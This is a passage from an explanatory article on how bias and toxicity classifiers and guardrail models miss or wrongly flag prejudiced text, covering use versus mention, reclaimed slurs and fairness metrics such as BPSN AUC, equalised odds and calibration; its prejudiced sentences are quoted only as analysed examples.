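The choice of classifier can also hide the gap from the people measuring it. Surana and colleagues tested a method for steering GPT-2, an old language model, away from toxic text. They counted an output as safe if its Perspective toxicity score was below 0.5. By that measure, all outputs were safe with ordinary prompts, and 98.5% were safe with prompts from ToxiGen. Any polite stereotype that Perspective missed was counted as safe, so the true share of harmless outputs could be well below 98.5%.

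### Which groups the scorers miss

The miss rates also differ between target groups, which is a form of classifier bias. Majumdar and colleagues compared each model's highest and lowest miss rates across demographic axes. Giving Llama Guard ten examples improved its overall performance but widened the gap between these rates from 51 to 76 percentage points. With the examples, it therefore missed more than three-quarters of the biased texts on at least one axis.

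The gap was 27 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 21 for DeBERTa. Prejudice about nationality and physical appearance was consistently among the hardest to identify. Physical appearance was the rarest axis in the data, which may explain part of this. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned models did best on socioeconomic status, which appeared in fewer texts than race or gender.

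About 12% of the biased texts target more than one axis, as in a ToxiGen sentence accusing "asian moms" of brainwashing their children. Majumdar and colleagues compared the miss rate on texts that target two axes with the rates on texts that target only one of the two, and reported the larger of the two differences.

| | Gender and sexual orientation | Gender and race |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, ten examples | 80 points | 72 points |
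| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 16 points | 9 points |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 44 points | 37 points |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 28 points | 31 points |

RoBERTa-large, another small fine-tuned model, had one of the smallest gaps between single axes, at 19 points, but a large gap on texts with two targets. A developer who checked only one axis at a time would have thought it one of the fairest models in the study. Some of these misses are probably partial. For example, a model might detect the race of the "asian moms" but not their gender. That would still be enough to flag the text, but it would distort any count of the groups targeted. The team also warns that good data on texts with several targets is scarce.

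### Newer guardrail models

Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and newer guardrails don't all share its weaknesses. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a "controversial" category between safe and unsafe. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. This lets a developer accept more false alarms to get fewer misses, but both modes apply the same safety policy, which isn't specifically about bias.

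*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) directly compares two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, on bias. It uses them to label language models' answers before and after compression, to test whether compression makes the answers more or less biased. A graduate student labelled 400 answers without seeing Llama Guard's verdicts. When Llama Guard's labels showed no change between the original and compressed model, they were right 88% of the time. When they showed a change, they were wrong so often that the true number of changes may have been only half the number detected. Qwen3Guard was more reliable when it detected a change, but it lost more accuracy in going from judging single answers to comparing pairs, so neither guardrail was better on every measure.

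A later release isn't always an improvement either. *SalamahBench* (2026) tests guardrails on unsafe replies in Arabic, covering general safety rather than bias. Qwen3Guard found 89% of the unsafe replies, Llama Guard 4 found 23%, and PolyGuard found 7%. Developers who want to detect prejudice in Arabic have reason to worry about a guardrail that misses three-quarters of unsafe replies, but even Qwen3Guard's 89% doesn't show how many stereotypes it would find.

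### Biased replies in ordinary conversation

Most of the tests so far use isolated texts. In conversation, a chatbot can show prejudice by agreeing with something a user has hinted at. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 240 stereotypes covering age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user, asking questions related to a stereotype without stating it and adapting each question to the chatbot's previous reply. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether each reply expressed the stereotype or reinforced it, for example by treating it as reasonable.

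Depending on the chatbot and the style of questioning, between 9% and 26% of the conversations contained at least one biased reply within five turns. The team then ran ShieldGemma on the finished conversations and treated the rest of a conversation as blocked once a question or reply scored 0.5 or more. This blocked much of an older benchmark that uses scripted and often openly prejudiced questions. It blocked fewer of the new conversations, and biased replies remained among those that passed. ShieldGemma's average score for the new replies was between 0.05 and 0.10, far below the threshold.

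Qwen3Guard missed some of the bias that GPT-4o-mini found. When the questions were designed to draw out bias indirectly, GPT-4o-mini found bias in 24% of the conversations with Google's Gemma 3, while Qwen3Guard marked replies as unsafe or controversial in only 5%. For another model, Olmo 3, both rates were about 15%, though the two classifiers may not have flagged the same conversations.

Readers may disagree about whether some of the replies that passed the filter are biased. In one conversation, the user asks whether it is a valid concern that children are more trouble than they're worth. The chatbot agrees that it is and adds that many people find parenthood rewarding. Both GPT-4o-mini and most of the human annotators marked this reply as biased, though many readers would see only a tactful answer. On 125 replies, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three annotators, all members of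 the research team, 79% of the time. Hida and colleagues also caution that the guardrails' policies don't match the paper's definition of bias. The experiment is good evidence that replies that reinforce a stereotype can pass a guardrail, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

### Bias that no single answer contains

Some bias would escape a guardrail even if its policy covered every stereotype. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (Jahara, Dredze and Levy, 2025) tested language models on puzzles whose clues determine who has which job, hobby or possession. Each puzzle came in matched versions. In one pair, the solution to the first version gives Nicholas an action film poster and Tara fairy lights, and the solution to the second swaps them. The logic is identical, so a model without gender bias should do equally well on both.

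The models did better when the answer matched a stereotype. On the smallest puzzles, Llama 3.1 70B completely solved 54% of the stereotypical versions and 38% of the reversed ones. On larger puzzles, which the models rarely solved completely, their mistakes also tended to follow stereotypes.

The researchers then gave Llama Guard 4 the larger puzzles with Llama 3.1's answers and asked it to look for implicit bias. In each set of 504 puzzles, it flagged one or two of the stereotypical versions, one of the reversed versions and none of the neutral versions, which had no gendered names. All the flagged puzzles involved health conditions, and Llama Guard labelled them as defamation, a category for false and damaging claims about real people. It apparently reacted to the sensitive subject rather than the gender bias.

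This miss differs from Llama Guard 3's failure to flag a demeaning joke. The puzzles reveal model bias, but the individual answers express no prejudice. "Tara has fairy lights" is harmless, and in the stereotypical version it is also correct. A bias scorer that flagged every stereotypical pairing would flag correct answers along with mistakes. Even a classifier that solved each puzzle to check the answer could only report that an answer was wrong, which might be an ordinary logic error. The bias appears only when someone counts the errors across hundreds of matched puzzles.

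## Text that mentions a prejudice without endorsing it

"All Muslims are terrorists" expresses bias because it *uses* a prejudiced claim. "The notion that all Muslims are terrorists is a harmful stereotype" contains the same four words but expresses no bias, because the writer only *mentions* the claim to reject it. Nagireddy and colleagues use this pair to explain why a bias detector that IBM had built kept flagging harmless text.

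Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, illustrate this with "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word "bananas", and "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it. The distinction also applies to whole claims, including prejudiced ones. A writer uses a prejudiced claim by asserting it and mentions it by reporting, quoting or rejecting it.

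A classifier that relies on individual words will easily confuse mentioning a prejudice with expressing it, because writers with opposed stances use some of the same words. Gligorić and colleagues compared 1,826 hateful or misleading statements with replies to them, and found that the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. Quotation marks would help a classifier, but people often leave them out online. Mentions are also rarer than expressions of prejudice, so a classifier can classify them badly and still have good overall accuracy.

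### IBM's second classifier

The IBM team had trained a detector with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to screen chatbot output for social bias. When it flagged too much harmless text, three of the researchers labelled answers from Meta's Llama 2 chatbot to find out why. Many of the wrongly flagged answers were refusals that began "It is not accurate to say that" and then repeated a prejudiced claim in order to reject it. The researchers had first suspected the chatbot's long, evasive style.

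To teach a classifier the difference, the team had another language model, Mixtral, list about 50 kinds of prejudice and write pairs of sentences about each, one biased and one unbiased. This produced just over 300,000 different sentences. The team trained a second classifier on them and combined it with the first in what they call a cascade:

1. The original detector reads a text. If it finds no bias, the text passes.
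2. If it finds bias, the second classifier labels the text as use or mention.
3. The system flags the text only if the label is "use".

The second classifier can only remove flags, so adding it to the original detector can reduce false positives but can also increase misses. The team measured both kinds of error on 10,396 texts, half of them hateful statements and half replies that rebut them.

| System | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
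|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| Second classifier alone | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| Cascade | 32.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama Guard | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.8% | 16.6% |

The cascade wrongly flagged about 2,600 fewer replies than the original detector but missed about 170 more hateful statements. The miss rate rose more on a smaller test of 180 texts, from 19% to 33%, while the rate of wrong flags fell from 90% to 32%.

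The second classifier did about as well alone as in the cascade. Its two error rates average 20.4%, compared with 20.5% for the cascade. (The paper gives 19.8% for the cascade, which doesn't match the error rates it reports.) Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the new training sentences, not from using two models. The original Llama Guard beat the cascade on both measures, but it has 7 billion parameters and takes far more compute to run.

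It is also unclear how much the new sentences taught the classifier about text that mentions a prejudice without endorsing it. One pair contrasts "Pagans are superficial and materialistic" with a sentence saying that pagans have different values and priorities. The second sentence is unbiased, but it doesn't quote, report or reject anyone's prejudice. A classifier trained on such pairs may learn to distinguish sweeping claims from qualified ones. That would help it classify many rebuttals correctly, but not a prejudiced claim quoted without comment.

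### What counter-speech leaves untested

The replies in IBM's test are counter-speech, which is speech that opposes the harmful speech of others. The team chose it because few datasets existed for testing the distinction between use and mention, but other researchers had already collected thousands of hateful statements with written rebuttals. The team could treat every statement as a use and every rebuttal as a mention without labeling the texts again.

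Counter-speech always expresses disapproval of the prejudice it mentions. Gligorić and colleagues point out that journalists, teachers, lawyers and people describing their own experiences also mention prejudice, often without saying that they disapprove. A classifier that relied on signs of disapproval could therefore classify every rebuttal in the test correctly and still flag a neutral court report.

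A classifier could also do well on this test by recognising the patient, explanatory tone of a rebuttal. This is risky because a sentence can reject one prejudiced claim while asserting another, as in this invented example: "It is inaccurate to say that all Muslims are terrorists, but most of them sympathise." If the second classifier took the opening words as a sign that the prejudice was only being mentioned, it would remove a correct flag. Counter-speech datasets aren't designed to include such sentences.

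Some rebuttals are also hard to understand without the remark they answer. One that Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged begins, "Even if all British Muslims had cancer, you are safe," and then explains that cancer isn't contagious. Someone who hadn't seen the original remark might well think the writer was hostile to British Muslims.

### Newer models

Large language models still make these errors, though fewer of them. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly classified 9% of counter-speech against hate as hate speech. When they had it classify hateful language directly as used or mentioned, it labeled 20% of the mentions as uses. Across counter-speech against hate and misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 16% of the texts whose mentions it had labeled as uses and 5% of those it had labeled correctly. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors.

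Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four newer models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short texts. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but one, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 texts that quote hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned the quotations. In one, the reason given for the flag was that the text repeated a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation".

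If that explanation is accurate, the model recognised the mention and flagged the text anyway. In the basic prompt, the model was asked only whether each text was hateful and was given no rule for quotations, so it may have applied a stricter rule than HateCheck's. That rule might suit a children's website, but a score based on it would measure offensive wording, not expressed bias. A model's explanation may also differ from how it reached its answer. *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists it as an open question whether researchers can trace the difference between use and mention inside a model.

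Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, turn the writer's stance into a number. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on several factors, including how much it concerned a harmful theme (*h*), how far its author approved (*a*), and how neutral or critical the author's stance was (*n*). A text counted as harmful in intention if it met three conditions:

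*h* > 3, *a* > 3 and *a* − *n* > 2

"All Muslims are terrorists" might score 9 for theme, 8 for approval and 0 for neutrality or criticism, which meets all three criteria for bias. A sentence that calls this idea a harmful stereotype might also score 9 for theme, but 0 for approval and 9 for neutrality or criticism, so it would not be flagged as biased.

Zhang and colleagues then gave other models a written version of this rule, which exempts quotation, criticism and reporting. In a set of 20,000 online comments, GPT-5.2 found only 33% of those labelled harmful in intention, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25%. A separate rule covered offensive wording but exempted joking or quoted words unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. Under that rule, the models mostly erred by flagging text that should have passed. They seem to have given too much weight to wording and too little to intention. The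 labels are only approximate, since human annotators agreed just 70% of the time on wording and 71% on intention.

Developers can write an exemption for mentions into a judge's prompt. The toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* includes a note that academic discussion and "direct quotes for analysis" are not inherently toxic. Such additions may not help every model equally. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) gave three small language models definitions of hate speech that varied in detail, and found that the effect depended on the model and the dataset.

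### Counting quoted opinions

Mastra's scorer follows the opposite rule and counts quoted opinions in the share it reports. Suppose a news report reads, "The minister said that women are too emotional to lead." If the judge counts the minister's view as the only opinion, the report gets 1.0, the highest bias score. If the reporter adds "The remark was disgraceful", one opinion in two is biased and the score falls to 0.5. Mastra's guide describes that score as a mix of reasonable points and subtle bias, though neither version of the report endorses the minister's view.

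The rule is even harder to apply to the refusals that IBM's detector misclassified. A judge could count "It is not accurate to say that all Muslims are terrorists" as one unbiased opinion and score it 0. It could also extract "all Muslims are terrorists" as a cited opinion and give the refusal a high score. Mastra's documentation doesn't specify which is correct.

One reason to count cited opinions is that people can spread a prejudice by attributing it to someone else. The earlier answer about leadership does this when it says people "often view" the invented Dravaren as suited to supportive roles. DeepEval's scorer leaves out attributed opinions, so it would miss the prejudice in that answer if it followed its definition strictly. A better rule would count a cited opinion only if the text endorses it or relies on it. The leadership answer relies on the stereotype to answer the user's question,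 while the news report doesn't rely on the minister's view.

### When the text alone isn't enough

Even a careful reader sometimes needs information that a classifier doesn't have.

When a news report quotes a slur, the wording usually shows that the slur is someone else's. A recording or transcript would settle whether that person said it. If the reporter invented the quotation, the slur is the reporter's own. A reader might also want to see the outlet's other articles, since an outlet can make a group look bad by selecting which genuine quotations to publish.

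Readers need little outside information to recognize "My boss told me he would never promote a Muslim" as a victim's account of prejudice. Even if the story is false, the writer is accusing the boss of prejudice, not expressing prejudice against Muslims. Shorter posts can be ambiguous. The writer of "Go back to your own country. Third time this week." might be complaining about hearing the phrase or boasting about saying it. The writer's earlier posts would probably make clear which.

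In July 2018, a small Texas newspaper posted the US Declaration of Independence on Facebook in twelve parts. Facebook blocked the tenth as hate speech. TheWrap's *Facebook Blocked* reports that this part included a paragraph calling Native Americans "savages". According to the fact-checking site Snopes, Facebook's staff decided that the algorithm had not accounted for the context and restored the post a day later.

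The paragraph in the Declaration of Independence expresses prejudice, but its date and source show that the prejudice is that of the people who wrote it in the 18th century. We can't tell from the date and source why someone posts it, because a person who hates Native Americans could quote the same paragraph with approval. Whether to flag it also depends on what the flag is for. A newspaper should be able to post the Declaration, but a company searching old texts for prejudice before training a language model might want to find that paragraph.

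A bigoted character's words in a novel are hard to judge without the rest of the book, including how the narrator and the other characters treat the bigot. *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections* (Stroshane, 2026), a post on the American Library Association's blog, criticises US governments for using AI to flag library books. The post is about books that officials consider "vulgar" rather than prejudiced, but the same difficulty arises. Stroshane argues that schools should judge books "taken as a whole", and that trained staff with access to the full text should decide.

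Stroshane also asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of books that a Texas politician had objected to, and got favourable answers. The answers show how much the prompt affects the verdict, but they are weak evidence about the books, because a request for merits is likely to produce some. Neither that request nor a search for objectionable passages would show whether a novel endorses its character's views.

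A racist joke can convey a stereotype even if the person telling it doesn't believe it. Other jokes ridicule the stereotype. For example, "Everyone knows women can't drive" reads as prejudice, but a rally champion might post it under a photograph of her trophy. A human reader would recognize the irony from the photograph and her identity, but a text classifier would receive only the five words.

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them, using it as a sign of pride or friendship. This is a use of the word rather than a mention, but without the hostile meaning. IBM's second classifier could therefore correctly label such a post as a use, and the cascade would still flag it.

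Knowing the author's identity helps with reclaimed words but doesn't always settle the case. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from the relevant communities whether they would report posts containing slurs against Black people, LGBTQ people or women, with 100 posts for each slur. The annotators judged each post twice, assuming in one case that its author belonged to the group and in the other that the author didn't. Their agreement was 0.18 when they assumed the author was a member and 0.15 when they assumed the opposite, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a slur counts as reclaimed also depends on the observer, according to *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024).

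In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight AI systems on the same 300 posts, taking the annotators' majority view as the correct answer. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, and only when their prompts included definitions. Because the annotators disagreed so often, some of the systems' errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. WildGuard, a guardrail model, flagged every reclaimed post. Disagreement among annotators can't explain that result, but the model's makers designed it to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts.

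Adding a statement to a guardrail's policy that reclaimed slurs are allowed can also lower its scores for abusive uses. When Chance and Chang added such a statement to ShieldGemma's policy, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

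## When the classifier itself treats groups unequally

When a classifier flags reclaimed slurs, its mistakes fall mainly on members of the groups those slurs insult. This is classifier bias. Any text classifier can have it, even one built to find prejudice, as Majumdar and colleagues showed when they found gaps between demographic axes in their test.

A classifier may score texts unequally because of the groups they mention or the group their author belongs to. Giving "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score is an example of the first kind of bias. The second kind occurs when a friendly remark gets a high score because its author writes in a dialect common among Black Americans, even if the remark mentions no group. Researchers have mostly measured the first kind, partly because website operators rarely know who their commenters are.

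### How identity terms came to raise the score

The word "gay" was far more common in the toxic comments that Jigsaw used for training than in the rest. Dixon and colleagues compared how often 51 hand-picked identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Queer" was five times as common in the toxic comments and "homosexual" four times. "Feminist" was equally common in both, and "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in the toxic ones. The network could have learned to use context to tell insults from ordinary mentions, but the data contained too few ordinary mentions to make it do so.

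The usual test on held-out comments reveals little about this bias, because most comments contain no identity term. The team therefore wrote templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]", and filled them with terms from the list. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same templates, so if the classifier makes more errors on one term than on another, the term must be causing the difference.

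To summarise the errors in one number, the team compared the false positive rate for each term, FPRₜ, with the rate for the whole test, FPR, and added up the differences:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

If the overall rate were 10%, a term with a rate of 40% would add 0.3 to the sum and a term with a rate of 2% would add 0.08. A classifier that treated all terms alike would get zero. The team calculated a second sum the same way for false negatives.

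The template test also let the researchers check their diagnosis. They trained a second network on the original comments plus 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly, and a third on the original comments plus 4,620 random passages. The sum for false positives fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed (an AUC of 0.959 instead of 0.960). Because extra text alone didn't help, the 29% drop is good evidence that the imbalance caused much of the bias. But most of the bias remained, and the remedy depends on somebody thinking of the right terms.

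### Measuring bias without a threshold

False positive rates depend on the threshold, and some websites use none because their moderators read the highest-scoring comments first. AUC doesn't require a threshold, but calculating it separately for each group can hide the bias completely. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that gives higher scores to any comment containing "short", toxic or not. Among those comments, it still ranks most toxic ones above most harmless ones, so its AUC for that group is 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall". The bias appears only when harmless comments about short people are ranked against toxic comments about everyone else.

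The team's first solution was *pinned AUC*. An evaluator mixes the comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole collection, then calculates the classifier's AUC on the mixture. In the imaginary case, this gives 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for "tall". Two years later, the team's *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) acknowledged that the measure can obscure bias unless the evaluator carefully controls the share of toxic comments in each group.

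Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) replaced it with three AUCs in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They call texts that mention a group the "subgroup" and all other texts the "background". They call harmless texts "negative" and toxic ones "positive".

- **Subgroup AUC** is the probability that a toxic subgroup text scores higher than a harmless subgroup text. A low value means that the classifier can't tell toxic from harmless when people discuss this group.
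- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) is the probability that a toxic background text scores higher than a harmless subgroup text. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) is the probability that a toxic subgroup text scores higher than a harmless background text. A low value warns of false negatives for the group.

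Eight invented scores are enough to show how the three differ.

| | Harmless texts | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Subgroup | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.85, 0.9 |

Within the subgroup, both toxic texts score higher than both harmless ones, so the Subgroup AUC is 1. Both toxic subgroup texts also score higher than both harmless background texts, so the BNSP AUC is 1. The BPSN AUC compares the two toxic background texts with the two harmless subgroup texts. Only one pair is out of order: the toxic background text at 0.6 scores lower than the harmless subgroup text at 0.7. The other three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75.

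At a threshold of 0.55, the classifier catches all four toxic texts but also flags half of the harmless subgroup texts and none of the harmless background texts. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would stop it from flagging the harmless subgroup text, but it would then miss the toxic background text scored at 0.6. No single threshold separates toxic from harmless texts in both groups. The ordinary AUC for all eight texts is still 15/16, or 0.94, which would suggest a good classifier.

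The same scores show what was wrong with pinned AUC. Suppose there are 100 background texts and 100 subgroup texts, half of each set toxic, with these scores in equal numbers. For simplicity, let the mixture contain only these texts. Of its 10,000 pairs of one toxic and one harmless text, 625 are in the wrong order, so the pinned AUC is 0.94. Now suppose 90 of the subgroup texts are toxic and only 10 are harmless. The classifier still treats harmless subgroup texts just as badly, but they take part in fewer of the comparisons. Only 125 of 8,400 pairs are in the wrong order, and the pinned AUC rises to 0.985, while the BPSN AUC stays at 0.75. Pinned AUC would therefore make the classifier seem less biased against a group that attracts a lot of abuse.

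Borkan and colleagues applied the three measures to two versions of Perspective, using the template sentences. In the first version, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. A later version, trained with added harmless examples, raised the AUC to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". Subgroup AUCs were at least 0.98 throughout, so the classifier could nearly always separate insults from harmless remarks about gay people, but it scored both too high.

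Even perfect AUCs can leave some bias undetected. If harmless texts about a group score 0.3, other harmless texts score 0.1, and all toxic texts score above 0.8, every toxic text still ranks above every harmless one. Borkan and colleagues' "average equality gap" can detect this bias because it compares harmless texts about the group with other harmless texts, and toxic texts about the group with other toxic texts. The gap is zero if neither set tends to score higher and reaches 0.5 if one always does. For "bisexual" in the later version of Perspective, the BPSN AUC was 0.99, but the gap for harmless sentences was 0.41. The operators of a site with a well-chosen threshold might never notice such a shift.

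Template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. The team had people label the toxicity of 1.8 million comments from online forums and record which groups 450,000 of them mentioned, including indirect mentions such as "same-sex marriage". Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates, so testing only on templates would have understated the problem. The later version was less biased on comments of under 100 characters, for which Jigsaw had added the most harmless examples, but its bias changed much less across comments of all lengths.

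### Equal error rates

The sums of differences in the template test came from an idea called *equalised odds*. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it for decisions such as lending. It requires that

P(flag | Y = y, A = 0) = P(flag | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Here A is the group and Y is the correct answer, with 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. The classifier must be equally likely to flag a toxic text whichever group it is about, and the same must hold for harmless texts. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, applies only to people who deserve the better outcome, such as borrowers who will repay. In moderation, the better outcome for a comment is staying online, so equal opportunity would require only equal false positive rates.

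Equalised odds differs from *demographic parity*, which requires flagging the same share of each group's texts. In Borkan and colleagues' data, about 28% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A classifier that made no errors would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity, because it would flag those unequal shares.

A website can sometimes equalise its error rates by using a different threshold for each group. In the example with eight scores, a threshold of 0.55 for the background and 0.75 for the subgroup removes every error. But the website would have to detect which group each text mentions, and it would flag a background text at 0.7 while passing a subgroup text with the same score. A moderator might reasonably object that a score of 0.7 should mean the same thing whatever the text is about.

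### Why equal errors and calibration conflict

That objection appeals to *calibration*. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the texts scored 0.7 are toxic, and calibrated within groups if this holds for each group separately. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that calibration within groups is generally incompatible with equal errors, though both sound like basic fairness. They count errors as equal if toxic texts have the same average score in both groups and harmless texts do too. A score can meet both of these conditions and be calibrated within groups only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate of toxic texts.

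To see why, let *p* be the base rate in a group, *x* the average score of its toxic texts, and *y* the average score of its harmless ones.

1. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score must equal its base rate: *p* = *p*·*x* + (1 − *p*)·*y*.
2. Rearranging gives *y* ÷ (1 − *x*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).
3. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so *p* must be the same too.

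The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which makes the division in the second step impossible. Otherwise, groups with different base rates must have different averages. For example, if the base rates are 28% and 8% and toxic texts average 0.6 in both groups, harmless texts would have to average 0.16 in the first group and 0.03 in the second.

A similar conflict affects flags. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR), precision and base rate in one equation:

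FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a classifier has 80% precision in both groups and misses 20% of the toxic texts in each. The next table shows the results for 1,000 comments that mention gay people and 1,000 others, with the same base rates as before.

| | Mention gay people | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 280 | 80 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 224 | 64 |
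| Harmless comments flagged | 56 | 16 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 56 of 720, or 7.8% | 16 of 920, or 1.7% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a harmless comment about gay people is more than four times as likely to be flagged. Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. Its scores were about equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants, but 45% of Black defendants who didn't reoffend had been labelled high-risk, compared with 23% of white ones. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

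This mathematics only partly supports a company that calls its classifier's unequal false positives unavoidable. Some difference may be unavoidable if the company insists on equal precision, but the equation also shows that a better classifier makes fewer such mistakes in every group. At a precision of 95%, the two false positive rates would be 1.6% and 0.4%. A difference in base rates also doesn't explain why a classifier would score "I am a gay man" as toxic. Dixon and colleagues reduced errors of that sort without making the classifier noticeably worse at its main task. The base rates themselves also come from human labels, which may be unfair to one of the groups.

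### Swapping the identity term

Error rates can be compared only if somebody has labelled the texts correctly. Another test needs no labels. The evaluator changes the identity term in a sentence and looks at whether the score changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call the ideal result *counterfactual token fairness*:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

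In this formula, f is the classifier's score, x the original text, x′ the text after the swap, and ε the largest difference the evaluator will accept. The team compared an ordinary toxicity classifier with three attempts to repair it. In the first, they replaced every listed identity term with the same marker, so the classifier couldn't tell which group a text mentioned. In the second, they added swapped copies of the training comments, each with the original comment's label. In the third, they penalized the classifier during training for giving different scores to a text and its swapped version. The table gives each classifier's toxicity scores for five sentences that begin "Some people are" and end with the word at the top of the column.

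| Classifier | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Terms hidden | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for differences | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The ordinary classifier's score for "Some people are gay" differs from its scores for the other four sentences by 0.78 on average. With swapped copies in the training data, the sentence still scores 0.82. Hiding the identity terms gives the first four sentences the same score, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags all four, though they are harmless. The sentence with "Christian" still scores differently because that word wasn't on the list of hidden terms. A classifier can therefore pass the swap test on these four sentences while misclassifying all of them, so an evaluator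 also needs to check its errors.

Equal error rates don't guarantee a good result on the swap test either. A classifier may label every comment in a test set correctly and still change its output after a swap, because swapping produces sentences that the test set doesn't contain. It may also give the same output after every swap but make more errors on comments about one group, if people tend to discuss that group in ways the classifier handles badly.

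Swapping a word can also change what a sentence means. "That's so gay" is a common insult but "That's so straight" isn't, so a good toxicity classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric, and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group. They suggest focusing on harmless comments, which usually stay harmless after a swap. This helps, but they acknowledge exceptions such as "black power", which becomes "white power", a slogan with a very different history.

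The objection matters in practice. On comments containing identity terms, the classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught, and it was right where the ordinary one was wrong in only 20 cases. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 missed comments had asymmetric swaps. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments didn't solve the problem, because the network came to treat the identity terms as near-synonyms and so still gave toxic comments similar scores after a swap.

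Some recent work on LLM judges still treats any difference as unfair. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked language models how likely a sentence was to be implicit hate speech, changing only the group it named. One model gave "should not be allowed to live here" a score of 0.88 when the sentence was about Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. When the scores vary too much, they tell the model to ignore the group and keep its scores within 0.02 of each other. The three scores then became 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73.

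The new scores are more equal but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers instructed the model to reduce the variation in scores, then measured fairness by how little the scores varied. The sentence about Black people would now be allowed on a site with a threshold of 0.8. Whether the original scores were unfair depends on the earlier question of whether prejudice is worse when it supports an existing hierarchy. Someone who thinks it is could defend a higher score for the sentence about Black people. The sentence about immigrants also differs in kind because people debate immigration as a matter of policy, though the wording here is hostile.

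### When the bias concerns the writer

Swapping identity terms can't detect bias based on how people write. Most of the evidence on this kind of bias concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For example, a speaker may leave out "is", as in "She tired", or use two negatives, as in "I ain't seen nobody", and neither is rude.

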